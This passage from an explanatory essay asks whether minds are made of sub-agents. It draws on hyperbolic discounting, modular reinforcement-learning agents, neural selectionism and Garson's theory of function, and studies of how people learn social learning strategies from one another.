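Minsky's agents are not meant to have small minds of their own. Builder by itself only switches other agents on and off, and the skill at building belongs to the whole group. Most of his agents would count as agents only in Okasha's weaker senses, which also cover hearts and thermostats. His theory therefore better supports the idea that a mind with goals can be made of parts without goals than the idea that a person is a crowd of agents.

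### Ainslie's bargaining selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie found a different source of inner conflict, in how people and animals value delayed rewards. He used the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of a reward, D is the delay before it arrives, k sets how steeply its value falls with delay, and V is its value now. This is called hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose an evening drink is worth 60 and a clear head exactly one day later is worth 100. With D in days and k = 1, which one a person prefers depends on when they consider the choice.

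| Time before the drink | Value of the drink | Value of a clear head |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 60/4 = 15 | 100/5 = 20 |
| 1 day | 60/2 = 30 | 100/3 = 33.3 |
| Half a day | 60/1.5 = 40 | 100/2.5 = 40 |
| None | 60/1 = 60 | 100/2 = 50 |

The day before, the person intends not to drink, but in the evening they prefer the drink. The discount factor γ used in reinforcement learning doesn't produce this reversal, because it multiplies a reward's value by the same amount for each day of delay. The ratio between the value of the drink and the value of the clear head therefore never changes. With γ = 0.9 per day, the clear head is always worth one and a half times as much as the drink.

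Ainslie treated the person at different times as a series of selves with partly conflicting interests. Tonight's self would like to drink while later selves stay sober, but it cannot control what they do. It can only set a precedent. Suppose the person believes that drinking tonight will lead to drinking on the next three nights as well, while staying sober tonight will lead to four sober nights. Valued from this evening, the two series are worth

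four drinks: 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125

four clear heads: 50 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 128.3

The person now prefers to stay sober, which is why Ainslie thought personal rules could strengthen the will. He also explained that they break down when the person can persuade themselves that tonight is a special occasion and sets no precedent, because the comparison then returns to 60 against 50.

Each of these selves is the whole person at a particular time, not a part of the brain, and a single system using Ainslie's formula would be enough to produce the conflict. A change of preference doesn't require hyperbolic discounting, either. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes a smoker who has decided to quit but reaches for a cigarette on seeing the packet, because a stored habit value still favours smoking. This reversal can occur even when the habitual and goal-directed systems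 discount the future at the same constant rate. We therefore cannot infer competing selves from a broken resolution alone.

### A separate learner for each need

Some computer models do give the parts different aims. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, simulated a creature with four needs, such as food and water, each met by its own resource, concentrated around one corner of a grid. The creature could see only the squares around it, and its internal supplies ran down as it moved. It did best by keeping all four supplies close to a target level of 5.

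One version used a single DQN, the type of program that learned to play Atari games. Its reward was the fall in a combined measure of how far the four supplies were from their targets. The other version used four smaller DQNs, which together had about as many connections as the single one. Each was rewarded based on only one supply.

Suppose all four supplies are at 2 and food then rises to 3. Under the formulas Dulberg and colleagues used, the food learner gets a reward of 3² − 2² = 5. The single learner gets √(4 × 3⁴) − √(3 × 3⁴ + 2⁴) ≈ 1.9, which does not show which need the creature met.

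To choose a move, the modular creature added up the four learners' values for each direction and usually went in the direction with the highest total. That move could be a compromise, as in this invented example with two needs.

| Move | Value to the food learner | Value to the water learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Up | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

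The creature goes up, which is neither learner's first choice.

The modular creature stabilised its supplies sooner than the single learner, which needed a long period of random moves at the start to find where things were. The modular creature did well with almost none. When the food learner led the creature towards food, the water learner also saw new parts of the grid. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one supply at 20, a level the networks had never encountered. The single learner then lost control of the other three supplies, but the modular creature kept them steady.

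The later paper *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) compared modular and single learners in a range of environments. The modular learners again explored without being made to, coped better with change, and kept working well as the number of needs grew. The paper suggests that similar advantages may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves". These results come from simulated creatures and do not show that brains have a separate learner for each need.

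Several learners can share one aim. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) discusses programs that keep a set of different policies or value estimates so that they can learn new tasks without losing what they learned before. In one such method, the learners work on the same problem and differ because they train on different samples of experience.

### When does a part have goals of its own?

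Conflict between parts of a brain does not show that each part is an agent. A heater and an air conditioner with different settings can work against each other all day, though neither wants anything. IAI's *You are both one self and many selves* says that without a theory of what a self is, it is hard to tell whether inner conflict shows that a person is more than one agent. But before a part's function no longer described it well enough, the part would have to work towards some outcome of its own, change its methods when they stopped working, and continue even when this harmed the whole.

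By this standard, the rat's habit system is a poor candidate for a separate agent. An overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it doesn't want, but the habit system doesn't want the food either. Its stored value for pressing doesn't indicate which food the lever brings. In Daw, Niv and Dayan's account, the habit system and the goal-directed system serve the same ends and differ only in how they estimate which actions will achieve them. On this view, the rat is one agent using two methods, just as a driver who sometimes follows a map and sometimes a remembered route is still one driver, even when the remembered route leads to a closed road.

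The modular creature's learners have a stronger claim to being agents. Each meets Butlin's conditions for an agent, since it learns from its own reward over a series of steps and its outputs affect what it encounters next. If the other three were switched off, the food learner would probably take the creature to the food and keep it there while its water ran out. But the designers included the food learner to help keep all four supplies steady, so it also has a function in the whole creature. Having a function does not rule out having a goal, just as an employee can do a job for the company while working for the pay.

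But these learners do not bargain. If the food learner inflated the value of going left to make the creature go that way, its prediction errors would later bring the estimate back down. We would have more reason to call a part an agent if it learned to influence the others or to change how the creature combined their values.

Whether several agents also make up one depends partly on how their preferences are combined. By adding the learners' values, the modular creature in effect ranks its moves on a single scale at each moment. Other arrangements produce no such ranking. *Selection processes for subagents* gives the example of a financial market in which people trade only if nobody loses by it. No series of trades can leave such a market worse off, but generally no single utility function explains what it does, because the result depends on who owned what at the start. Similarly, suppose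 that one part of an animal wanted warmth, another wanted food, and either could veto a move. The first would veto leaving a warm burrow and the second would veto leaving a field with food, so the animal would stay in whichever place it started, and we could not say which it preferred.

It is unclear whether real brains contain parts with separate rewards. Dulberg and colleagues note doubts about whether the brain measures all its needs on a common scale. But the dopamine neurons in monkeys that gave similar bursts for apple and juice suggest that at least some learning uses a shared signal. To look for separate learners, researchers could do what the simulation did and hold one of a rat's needs at an unnatural level, for example by stimulating neurons that produce hunger. They could then see whether the rat still learned to manage its other needs.

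To treat a part of the brain as an agent, one would have to show that the part had a goal. Experiments that damage specific areas of rats' brains come closest to testing this. Rats that have lost the dorsolateral striatum still adjust how much they press a lever for food when the food's value changes, while rats that have lost the prelimbic cortex do not. So the circuits that include the prelimbic cortex are necessary for pursuing the food as a goal. But these circuits do not get hungry, taste the food or feel sick, and they depend on the rest of the animal for the food's current value. That is a good reason to say that the rat wants the food and that its prefrontal cortex helps it act on that desire.

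## Is there natural selection inside a single brain?

A circuit such as the prelimbic cortex seems too dependent on the rest of the animal to have goals of its own. But some neuroscientists have compared much smaller parts of the brain to organisms in an evolving population. In their view, a brain develops and learns by producing many variants, such as extra synapses, and keeping the ones that work. If this is natural selection, evolution between generations has produced a second evolutionary process inside each animal's brain.

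### Overproduction and pruning

The best-known early version is the selective stabilisation of synapses, which Jean-Pierre Changeux and Antoine Danchin described in a 1976 review. They had published a mathematical model of it with Philippe Courrège in 1973, according to Academia Europaea's *Jean-Pierre Changeux*. In their account, genes set the general plan of a network, and growing nerve fibres then form more synapses than the adult will have. Activity in the network determines whether each new synapse stabilises or degenerates. Genes would then not need to specify every connection, which would ease the genomic bottleneck.

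*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) describes two examples of such pruning. In one, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre in a newborn rat. Two weeks later only one does, because one successful connection drives out the others.

The second example comes from experiments on kittens in the 1960s. Most neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes. If an experimenter covers one eye from birth, within a few months most of these neurons respond only to the other eye, and they still do after the cover comes off. Disuse alone can't explain the result, because kittens with both eyes covered keep neurons that respond to both. The active synapses from the open eye must somehow eliminate the inactive ones. Researchers still disagree about whether the same competition shapes the visual cortex of a kitten that grows up normally.

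The loss of surplus synapses is well established, but it may not explain most of a brain's wiring. Quartz and Sejnowski (1997), in *The neural basis of cognitive development*, objected that selectionists focus on loss even though the cortex develops mainly by growing. In their view, which they call neural constructivism, activity from the environment interacts with growth, increasing what the cortex can represent.

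Dehaene-Lambertz and Dehaene (1997) replied that the same findings fit several overlapping stages of overproduction and selection. Some earlier selectionist accounts had also included more than one round. Cziko's *Brain Evolution and Development* quotes one in which synapses multiply in successive waves from birth to puberty.

Both sides expect growth, so finding more of it can't settle the argument. It matters more whether activity steers new synapses to useful places or only determines which of many haphazard ones survive. The more activity steers growth, the less selection is needed to explain why synapses end up where they are useful.

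### Edelman's neuronal groups

Gerald Edelman proposed a more ambitious theory, neuronal group selection, in 1978 and developed it in a 1987 book. It applies to groups of hundreds to thousands of strongly connected neurons. Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, a later review, gives its three main claims:

1. Development produces variation. Cells divide, move, connect and die in ways that genes do not fully determine, so every brain starts with its own varied set of groups, the primary repertoire.
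2. Experience selects among the groups. It strengthens some synapses and weakens others, mostly without major changes in anatomy. Groups whose responses helped the animal become more likely to respond to similar signals later, and they form the secondary repertoire.
3. Re-entrant signalling coordinates the groups. Groups in different areas exchange signals in both directions along many parallel connections. When a cat watches a rolling ball, for example, separate areas respond to its colour, shape and motion, and re-entry links these responses without any master area to combine them.

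Edelman cites recordings from cats watching a moving bar. Neighbouring neurons fired together in a rhythm of about 40 cycles per second. Distant neurons also fired in step, even those in opposite halves of the brain, unless researchers had cut the fibres between the halves. The recordings are evidence that neurons work in coordinated groups, but not that experience selected those groups from a varied repertoire.

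### Crick's objection

Darwinian selection requires variation, differential success and heredity. The biologist John Maynard Smith described it as requiring units that multiply and pass on their characteristics, sometimes inexactly. A mule does not qualify because it has no offspring. Fire multiplies, but it does not qualify either, because a new fire does not inherit the features of the old one.

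| Candidate | Variation | Differential success | Heredity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice in a field | They differ in their genes | Some leave more offspring | Offspring inherit their parents' genes |
| Synapses on a young rat's muscle fibre | They differ in activity | One stays and the others withdraw | None, because the survivor makes no copies |
| Edelman's neuronal groups | They differ in wiring | Some become more likely to respond | None, because no group passes its wiring to another |

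Francis Crick raised this problem in a 1989 review of Edelman's book. According to *The Neuronal Replicator Hypothesis*, a talk abstract, he called the theory "Neural Edelmanism" because he could find nothing in it that multiplied and passed on variations. Crick accepted that strengthening some synapses over others is a kind of selection, but he pointed out that almost every theory of neural networks would then be a theory of selection.

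The mathematics supports him on this. When a Bayesian predictor sees a coin land heads, the probabilities of the two possible coins might change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. If two types of animal were equally common and had fitnesses of 0.9 and 0.1, their frequencies would change in exactly the same way. Many rules for learning from reward also have this form:

dp/dt = ηp(R − R̄)

Here p is the probability of an action, η is the learning rate, R is the average reward for that action, and R̄ is the average reward for all actions. An action with above-average reward becomes more likely, just as a gene variant with above-average fitness becomes more common. Nothing has to reproduce in either case.

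Edelman thought his critics had misunderstood selection. Experience amplifies some groups of synapses instead of making copies of them, and he considered that enough. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, trace the disagreement to two meanings of the word. The broader one comes from an equation by George Price:

w̄Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

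In this equation, z is some trait of a unit, w is its success, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, cov(w, z), is positive when units with more of the trait do better. The last term covers changes in the units themselves, such as mutations. Price's equation has no term for copying, and he said it applied even to choosing a radio station by turning a dial. Edelman's groups fit the equation but fail Maynard Smith's test, so Fernando and colleagues call Edelman's theory selectionist but not Darwinian.

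### Reweighting old patterns and evolving new ones

A small example illustrates this difference. Suppose a task requires six neurons to fire together. We write each firing pattern as six digits, with 1 for a neuron that fires and 0 for one that stays silent, and score it by its number of 1s. The brain starts with four patterns and is equally likely to use any of them. In each round, it multiplies each pattern's probability by its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent.

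| Pattern | Score | Share at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110000 | 2 | 25% | 16.7% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 111000 | 3 | 25% | 25% | 15.8% | 0.3% |
| 001110 | 3 | 25% | 25% | 15.8% | 0.3% |
| 111100 | 4 | 25% | 33.3% | 66.4% | 99.4% |
| Average score | | 3 | 3.17 | 3.64 | 3.99 |

By Price's equation, the average score first rises by the covariance of score and success divided by the average success, which is 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17. But the average can never exceed 4, because the solution, 111111, is not among the patterns.

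Now suppose that the brain keeps the best pattern in each round and replaces the other three with copies of it, each with one randomly chosen neuron switched. A copy of 111100 has a 2 in 6 chance of scoring 5, so the chance that at least one of the three does is 1 − (4/6)³ ≈ 0.70. Once the best pattern scores 5, the chance of reaching 6 in any round is 1 − (5/6)³ ≈ 0.42. The brain will find the solution after an average of 1/0.70 + 1/0.42 ≈ 3.8 rounds.

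A brain could also find a new pattern without copying, by changing one neuron at a time in a single pattern and undoing any change that made it worse. Starting from 111100, this would take nine tries on average. The copying method makes three tries per round, or about 11 in total, so on this easy problem it is faster but doesn't reduce the number of tries.

Copying can matter much more on harder problems. Fernando and colleagues compared search methods on a simulated robot that had to steer towards a white triangle and ignore a rectangle while the lighting varied. Each method could test 8 million candidate designs. The best method with copying reached the top score of 1 in all 85 runs. An otherwise identical method that gave better candidates more tries but never copied them averaged 0.38. Methods that improved one design at a time and restarted from random points averaged 0.15 or less. These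 simpler methods can do as well or better when a problem has many smooth, easily reached peaks. The comparison is a reason to look for copying in brains, but Fernando and colleagues do not suggest that real neural networks develop as the robot's did.

### Patterns that copy themselves

In 2010 Fernando, Goldstein and Szathmáry proposed the neuronal replicator hypothesis, which holds that the brain contains units that multiply. In their model, these units are patterns of activity. Each neuron in one layer can stay on or off, and connects to a partner in a second layer. When a gate between the layers opens, the second layer takes on the first layer's pattern and keeps it after the gate closes. An error in the transfer acts as a mutation, which later copies can inherit.

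Copying the wiring of a circuit is harder. The model in *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* uses a rule that strengthens a synapse when the neuron before it fires just ahead of the neuron after it. If one circuit's signals drive a second circuit that follows this rule, the second tends to develop the same connections. But different wirings can produce the same signals, so the early models needed extra neurons to correct copying mistakes. These models evolved circuits of only 20 to 30 neurons.

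In *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* (2017), Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues simulated both reweighting and evolution with 20 networks of 200 neurons each. Every network stored some patterns and tended to return the one closest to its input. In each round, the program selected the best output and sent slightly altered copies of it to all the networks as their next input. Without learning, the networks found only the best pattern already stored. When the program also retrained some networks on altered copies of the best output, the networks reached a target that none of them had stored.

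A larger version with 100,000 neurons found the best of 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns in about 10,000 steps. Every neuron within a network was connected to every other, which Szilágyi and colleagues accept is unrealistic. The program scored each pattern by comparing it with answers the researchers had supplied, whereas a brain with a new problem would have to judge its attempts without knowing the answer.

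No one has yet shown that brains copy patterns in this way. In 2012 Fernando and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether such units exist, though they had some circumstantial evidence, such as signs that one neuron can acquire another's pattern of responses. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* (2015) reported that there was still no experimental verification. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) still describes the proposed mechanisms as hypothetical. It also discusses Dragoi's suggestion that networks in the hippocampus start with patterns of activity that experience then selects and modifies. This idea is closer to Edelman's theory than to the replicator hypothesis, because it does not require one pattern to produce another.

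Research on problem-solving doesn't settle the matter either. *Search and insight processes in card sorting games* describes an evolutionary program that solved a simplified version of a puzzle in which a gardener must plant four trees equally far from one another, which requires putting one on a hill or in a hollow. This shows that an evolutionary search can find the answer, but not that people find it that way. Better evidence would be a pattern that passed from one group of neurons to another and picked up a chance error that reappeared in later copies.

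### New functions within a lifetime

Even if nothing in the brain makes copies of itself, selection among synapses may help determine their functions. On the usual selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured its ancestors. Garson generalises this theory so that reproduction isn't required. He argues that a trait's function is whatever activity helped it reproduce or persist better than its rivals within a population.

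Garson defends this by appealing to three things a theory of function should do. It should distinguish functions from lucky accidents, such as a nose's usefulness for holding up glasses. It should help explain why a trait exists, and it should allow for failure, since a broken arm still has a function. Garson thinks selection among synapses meets these conditions as well as natural selection does. In the kitten with one eye covered, the surviving synapses are there because they carried visual information, and they could fail to carry it. He therefore sees no good reason to say that only things that reproduce can acquire new functions.

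The philosopher Ruth Millikan would say instead that natural selection gave the brain a general capacity to adjust to its circumstances, and that the synapses derive their function from this capacity. Garson considers this needlessly roundabout. The choice between the two views affects how far an animal's purposes come from its own life. The function of the kitten's synapses ultimately goes back to its ancestors on Millikan's view, but on Garson's it comes from what happened to this kitten, so a littermate with the other eye covered would have synapses with different functions.

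The two sources can also conflict. After the cover comes off the kitten's eye, the visual cortex hardly responds to that eye, even though the eye is healthy. This looks like a defect given what visual cortex evolved to do, but the surviving synapses are doing what they were kept for.

However, a synapse can have a function without having a goal, just as a stag's antlers do. Garson suggests that learning could recruit an internal state to guide behaviour, as Dretske's theory requires, through selection among synapses. This would connect new functions to an animal's reasons for acting, but the animal's ancestry would still matter.

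Rats that can stimulate dopamine neurons in their own midbrain will do so vigorously. Garson regards this as an accidental effect of those neurons, not their function. But he also holds that trial-and-error learning gives a behaviour the function of producing the reward that reinforced it. On this view, if a rat learns to press a lever for the stimulation, the pressing has a function that no ancestor's behaviour had. The rat learned to press the lever during its own life, but it finds the stimulation rewarding because of its ancestry. An individual can therefore be the source of an aim without being the source of the standard by which learning selected it.

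### Does every surviving synapse have a purpose?

Under Garson's theory, not every synapse that survives gains a new function. A synapse may strengthen just because the neurons on either side of it are often active together. If no rival synapse loses out, Garson does not count this as selection. Inborn synapses can have functions, but these come from natural selection.

The theory may still cover too much. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones, but hardness is not their function. Garson replies that scattered rocks are not a population, because the survival of one makes no difference to the others. The philosopher Karen Neander asked him about rocks in a pile, where the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson responds with a measure of how closely a group's members affect one another, which is the number of pairs that interact divided by the number of possible pairs. In a pyramid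 of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, which gives 0.4. For synapses competing for one muscle fibre, the figure is close to 1.

Garson admits that any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, and a cut-off wouldn't exclude a pile of three rocks that all touch one another. Their figure is 3/3 = 1, as high as for the synapses. They also fit the definition of a population in *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024), because they affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Garson could exclude them by requiring competition for a limited number of places, since only one synapse can keep the muscle fibre, whereas all three rocks might survive. But he also allows populations whose members only cooperate, so he would have to narrow his theory.

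Even a narrower theory would give functions to a huge number of synapses. This is harmless if a function is only what something is for, since heart valves have functions and nobody concludes that the heart is full of agents. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) mentions theories that treat synapses as self-interested agents. Treating them this way might help predict which synapses survive, but it makes them only as-if agents. Nothing in the experiments on kittens or rats suggests that a synapse tries a different method when it is about to be eliminated.

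## What happens when people learn from others how to learn?

People can show or tell one another how to learn, although they can't transfer trained synapses. A child who hears that a certain mushroom is poisonous has learned a fact. A child who tends to believe older people about mushrooms has a bias about whom to copy, which affects many of the facts the child learns. If a teacher shows the child how to use an identification key, the child has learned a way of learning and can use it on mushrooms neither of them has seen.

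Psychologists have described at least 26 social learning strategies, such as copying the majority or successful people, and many theories treat them as fixed rules. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, found that people can learn these strategies from reward, so biases about whom to copy need not be inborn. In one experiment, 285 people chose repeatedly between two coloured squares while seeing what others had chosen. For some participants the majority's choice was the better one, and for the rest the minority's was. Everyone then saw two new squares that gave equal rewards. Of the people who had done well by following the majority, 92 per cent followed it on their first new choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had done well by going against it. In the researchers' model, people learn how much weight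 to give to other people's choices in the same way they learn about anything else that predicts reward.

### Cognitive gadgets

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture, rather than genes, passes on some of the main tools people use to learn from one another. These include imitation, mindreading (working out what others think and feel) and explicit rules about whom to learn from. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019), she compares these tools to reading. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for natural selection to have built brain mechanisms for reading, yet people who learn to read develop such mechanisms. On her account, genes provide a friendlier temperament than our primate ancestors had, a tendency from birth to attend to faces and voices, and stronger versions of learning abilities that other animals share. Starting from these,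 children develop imitation and the other tools through contact with other people.

How children copy facial expressions is puzzling because they can't see their own faces. Heyes thinks they learn to link the sight of a movement with making it, for example by looking in mirrors or having adults copy them. A large study of newborns found no imitation of any of the 11 gestures it tested. Training can also change what people imitate. Adults don't usually imitate robots, but after briefly making the same movements as a robot, they imitated robots as much as people.

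Some of her evidence on mindreading comes from deaf people in Nicaragua. One group learned a new sign language when it had very few signs for mental states, and a later group learned it when it had more. The earlier group did worse on a test of understanding that someone else can hold a false belief, even though they were ten years older and had had more time to work this out by themselves. This suggests that conversation matters for learning it.

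Heyes thinks most decisions about whom to copy come from ordinary attention and association. From the age of four or five, in Heyes's view, people also use rules they can state, such as "copy the boat builder with the biggest fleet". In one experiment, people relied more on advice when they believed the advisers wanted to help them. This effect disappeared when they heard that the advisers didn't know which option they were recommending. The rules also vary between cultures. Fijians, for example, are less likely than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education.

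### Replies to Heyes

Nativists, who think such abilities are largely inborn, dispute this evidence. In a commentary published with Heyes's précis, the psychologist Marco Del Giudice pointed out that she had misreported a study of two-year-old twins. Identical twins in the study were more alike in their imitation than fraternal twins, and genetic differences accounted for an estimated 30 per cent of the variation between children. Heyes had written that identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins.

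Del Giudice added that such figures are weak evidence either way. The corresponding figure for interest in and aptitude for chess is about 40 to 50 per cent, although people invented chess. An ability that selection had made genetically the same in everyone could have a figure of zero. He also thinks that Heyes overlooks the possibilities between instinct and gadget. Children prefer sweet tastes to bitter ones from birth, for instance, but learn their other food preferences over years. Imitation might develop similarly, with genes steering what children learn.

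Heyes admitted the mistake but replied that her case for imitation rests on experiments such as the one with robots. These experiments show that experience can change imitation in adults, as her theory predicts, but they don't show that infants first acquire it in the same way.

Heyes also proposes that gadgets spread because groups with them did better than groups without them. Morin, in *Did social cognition evolve by cultural group selection?*, objects that not even literacy spread this way, and asks why imitation or mindreading should have. The origins of those two abilities are still disputed. Heyes's claim about explicit rules is easier to accept, since people do tell one another whom to trust and how to study.

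### Does copying make everyone better off?

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that social learning need not benefit a species. He imagined animals in a changing environment. Some find out for themselves what to do, at some loss of fitness, while others copy a random member of the previous generation.

Suppose that there are two possible environments and that a different behaviour suits each. An animal scores 20 if its behaviour suits the current environment and 0 if it doesn't. Finding out costs 5, so an individual learner always scores 15. Copying is free. In each generation there is a 20 per cent chance of an upheaval, after which the two environments are equally likely. Behaviour that was right one generation ago is therefore still right 90 per cent of the time, and a single copier among individual learners scores 18 on average. But as copying spreads, copiers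 increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. If p is the proportion of copiers, Rogers's formula gives them an average score of

10 + 8(1 − p)/(1 − 0.8p)

| Proportion of copiers | Copier's score | Individual learner's score | Average for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 15 | 15.8 |
| 75% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 90% | 12.9 | 15 | 13.1 |
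| Almost 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Selection favours copying until 75 per cent of the animals copy. Every animal then scores 15, the same as if copying had never evolved. *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) calls copiers "information scroungers" because they get, with little effort, information that others worked to find.

Rogers concluded that if human culture does help, the reason must be something his model leaves out. One possibility is that people check what they copy. Suppose each animal copies first, notices, without lowering its score, whether the behaviour works, and learns for itself only if it doesn't. Everyone then ends up with the right behaviour, so copying again works 90 per cent of the time in the next generation. The average score is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 15 = 19.5. A plain copier in this population would score 18, so selection would not bring plain copying back.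 *Model 18*, a tutorial on simulating the evolution of social learning, reproduces Rogers's result and then presents a learning strategy that avoids it.

### The social learning tournament

Theorists can analyse only a few simple strategies mathematically. To compare many more, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues held a computer tournament with a €10,000 prize and received 104 entries (*Why Copy Others?*, 2010).

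Each simulated animal faced a bandit with 100 arms, which stood for 100 possible behaviours. A few behaviours paid well, most did not, and the payoffs changed at random from time to time. In each round, an animal chose one of three moves:

- **Innovate** revealed the payoff of a random behaviour that was new to the animal.
- **Observe** showed, with some error, what one or more other animals were doing and how much they earned.
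- **Exploit** performed a behaviour the animal already knew. Only this move earned anything.

Each animal had a 1 in 50 chance of dying in each round. When one died, animals with a higher average lifetime payoff were more likely to produce its replacement, which usually inherited its parent's strategy. Strategies first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed together.

The tournament's winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing. This was surprising, because observing took as long as innovating, and 53 per cent of Observe moves in the first stage added no new behaviour. Copying was worthwhile because the other animals usually performed the best behaviour they knew. If payoffs follow the tournament's distribution and average 10, the better of two random behaviours is worth 15 on average, and the best of three about 18. In simulations where animals did not select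 their best behaviour to perform, copying did poorly.

Discountmachine also trusted old information less. Like the runner-up, it estimated what a behaviour would now pay as

w(1 − q)ⁱ + m(1 − (1 − q)ⁱ)

where w is the payoff the animal last recorded, i is the number of rounds since then, q is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any one round, and m is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. If a behaviour paid 30 ten rounds ago, the average is 10 and q is 0.1, the estimate is about 17.

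But among the tournament's ten finalists, strategies that ranked higher tended to earn less when every animal in a population used them. The strategies that only observed relied on others to discover new behaviours. When every animal used one of these strategies, new behaviours could come only from mistakes in copying, and earnings fell when Rendell and colleagues ruled out these mistakes. Rogers's warning therefore still applies to animals that copy well.

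### Passing on a method

The simulated animals copied single behaviours. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) studied how people pass on a method for finding something out. Each of the 3,450 participants had to put six images into a hidden order. When a participant compared two images, the images swapped places if they were in the wrong order. Participants earned more if they made fewer comparisons.

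Two methods were much more common than the others. In selection sort, the player compares the first position with each later one, then the second with each later one, and so on, which always takes 15 comparisons for six images. In gnome sort, the player compares neighbours. If two images swap, the player keeps comparing the one that moved forward with the image before it until it stops swapping, then returns to where the first swap happened and continues. Suppose four images start in the order 2, 3, 1, 4. Comparing 2 with 3 changes nothing. Comparing 3 with 1 swaps them, and so does comparing 2 with 1. The player then goes back, compares 3 with 4, and finishes after four comparisons, while selection sort would take six. With six images, gnome sort sometimes takes only five.

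Participants in 20 populations passed on their methods over 12 generations through demonstrations and written descriptions. In half the populations, people could see how members of the previous generation had scored before choosing whom to learn from.

| | Learned alone | Learned from others, scores hidden | Learned from others, scores visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 1) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
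| Average score in generations 9 to 12 | Not applicable | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Main method in later generations | Not applicable | Selection sort in 9 of 10 populations | Gnome sort in 8 of 10 populations |

Gnome sort was rare and hard to pass on. Only 13 per cent of people who learned alone used it, and about 65 per cent of those who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers themselves. It survived where scores were visible because many people chose to learn from its users. In a follow-up experiment, people given extra practice alone, 52 trials in all, still did worse than those who had been able to choose whom to learn from. In another, demonstrations passed on complex methods better than written descriptions did, so people can transmit a method without putting all of it into words.

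Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations*, used a task in which the best strategy was to accept early losses for larger gains later. In 15 all-human populations, only one of 600 people discovered it. Another 15 populations each included, in their first generation, three computer programs that had learned the strategy by reinforcement learning. In nine of these populations, people in every later generation used the strategy. About 30 to 50 per cent of the people in each later generation mentioned accepting losses when they described their approach. An earlier experiment, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, found that the benefit of adding an algorithm did not last, and that people seemed to copy it less than they copied equally successful people.

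### Teaching people how to learn

According to *Durability of Students’ Learning Strategies Use and Beliefs Following a Classroom Intervention* (2025), students usually get little or no instruction in how to learn, and often highlight, reread and cram. They remember more if they test themselves and spread out their study. But *Retrieval practice enhances learning in real primary school settings* (2025) describes findings that learners rated these methods below rereading and cramming even after trying them, apparently because people tend to think a method is working less well when it takes effort.

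Chen, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *A strategic mindset predicts and promotes effective learning and academic performance*, tried to teach students a more general habit of asking themselves questions such as "Is there a way to do this even better?" when stuck. In a randomised experiment with 1,070 secondary school students in Singapore, an online exercise led some students to report using more effective strategies, which in turn improved their exam results. The gains appeared only among academically better-prepared students and in favourable peer groups. Such questions may help only those who know of a better method or can find one.

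### Ways of learning that people can choose

A person can change how they learn because of something they have read, without waiting for natural selection or rewards to change it. For example, a student who hears about experiments on rereading can criticise their own study method and replace it before the next exam.

Ways of learning can also spread for reasons other than benefit to the learners or their genes, and a method needs no interests of its own to spread this way. In the populations where Thompson and colleagues hid the scores, selection sort became the main method because it was easier to pass on, although gnome sort would have earned people more. Cramming may survive partly because it feels effective. Heyes notes that a gadget can spread because its users have more students, not just more babies.

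Adopting a strategy for a reason may be a clearer mark of agency than having one that evolution or dopamine produced. As in outcome devaluation, an experimenter can remove the reason for a strategy and see whether the person drops it before experiencing any new results. The people who stopped relying on advisers' good intentions after hearing that the advisers knew nothing useful passed a test of this kind. Schultner and colleagues didn't run one on the people who had learned to avoid the majority, so those people may have had a reason or just a trained tendency.

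Passing such a test is good evidence of agency, and so is a student's deliberate plan for revision. Having an inborn or reward-trained strategy is not in itself evidence of agency, but it doesn't count against agency either, since a rat that stops pressing a lever for devalued food is pursuing a goal even though it never chose how to learn.

However, people often have a reason to use a rule or method but don't understand why it works. Heyes compares someone following a rule about whom to copy to a cook who bakes a cake at 180 degrees without knowing the chemistry. Participants who learned gnome sort from a high scorer had a good reason to trust that person, but may not have known why the method worked. People also don't choose all their standards, because choosing has to start from some unchosen standard, just as learning has to start from some unlearned rule. For example, a student may pick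 a study method because it raises exam marks without having decided to care about exams.

How someone came by a strategy matters less than whether they would now give it up for a good reason. Someone who learned as a child to spread out their revision, and has never thought about it since, may still be willing to stop if they learned that it doesn't work. If so, they have as good a claim to be acting for a reason as someone who chose the method after reading the research.

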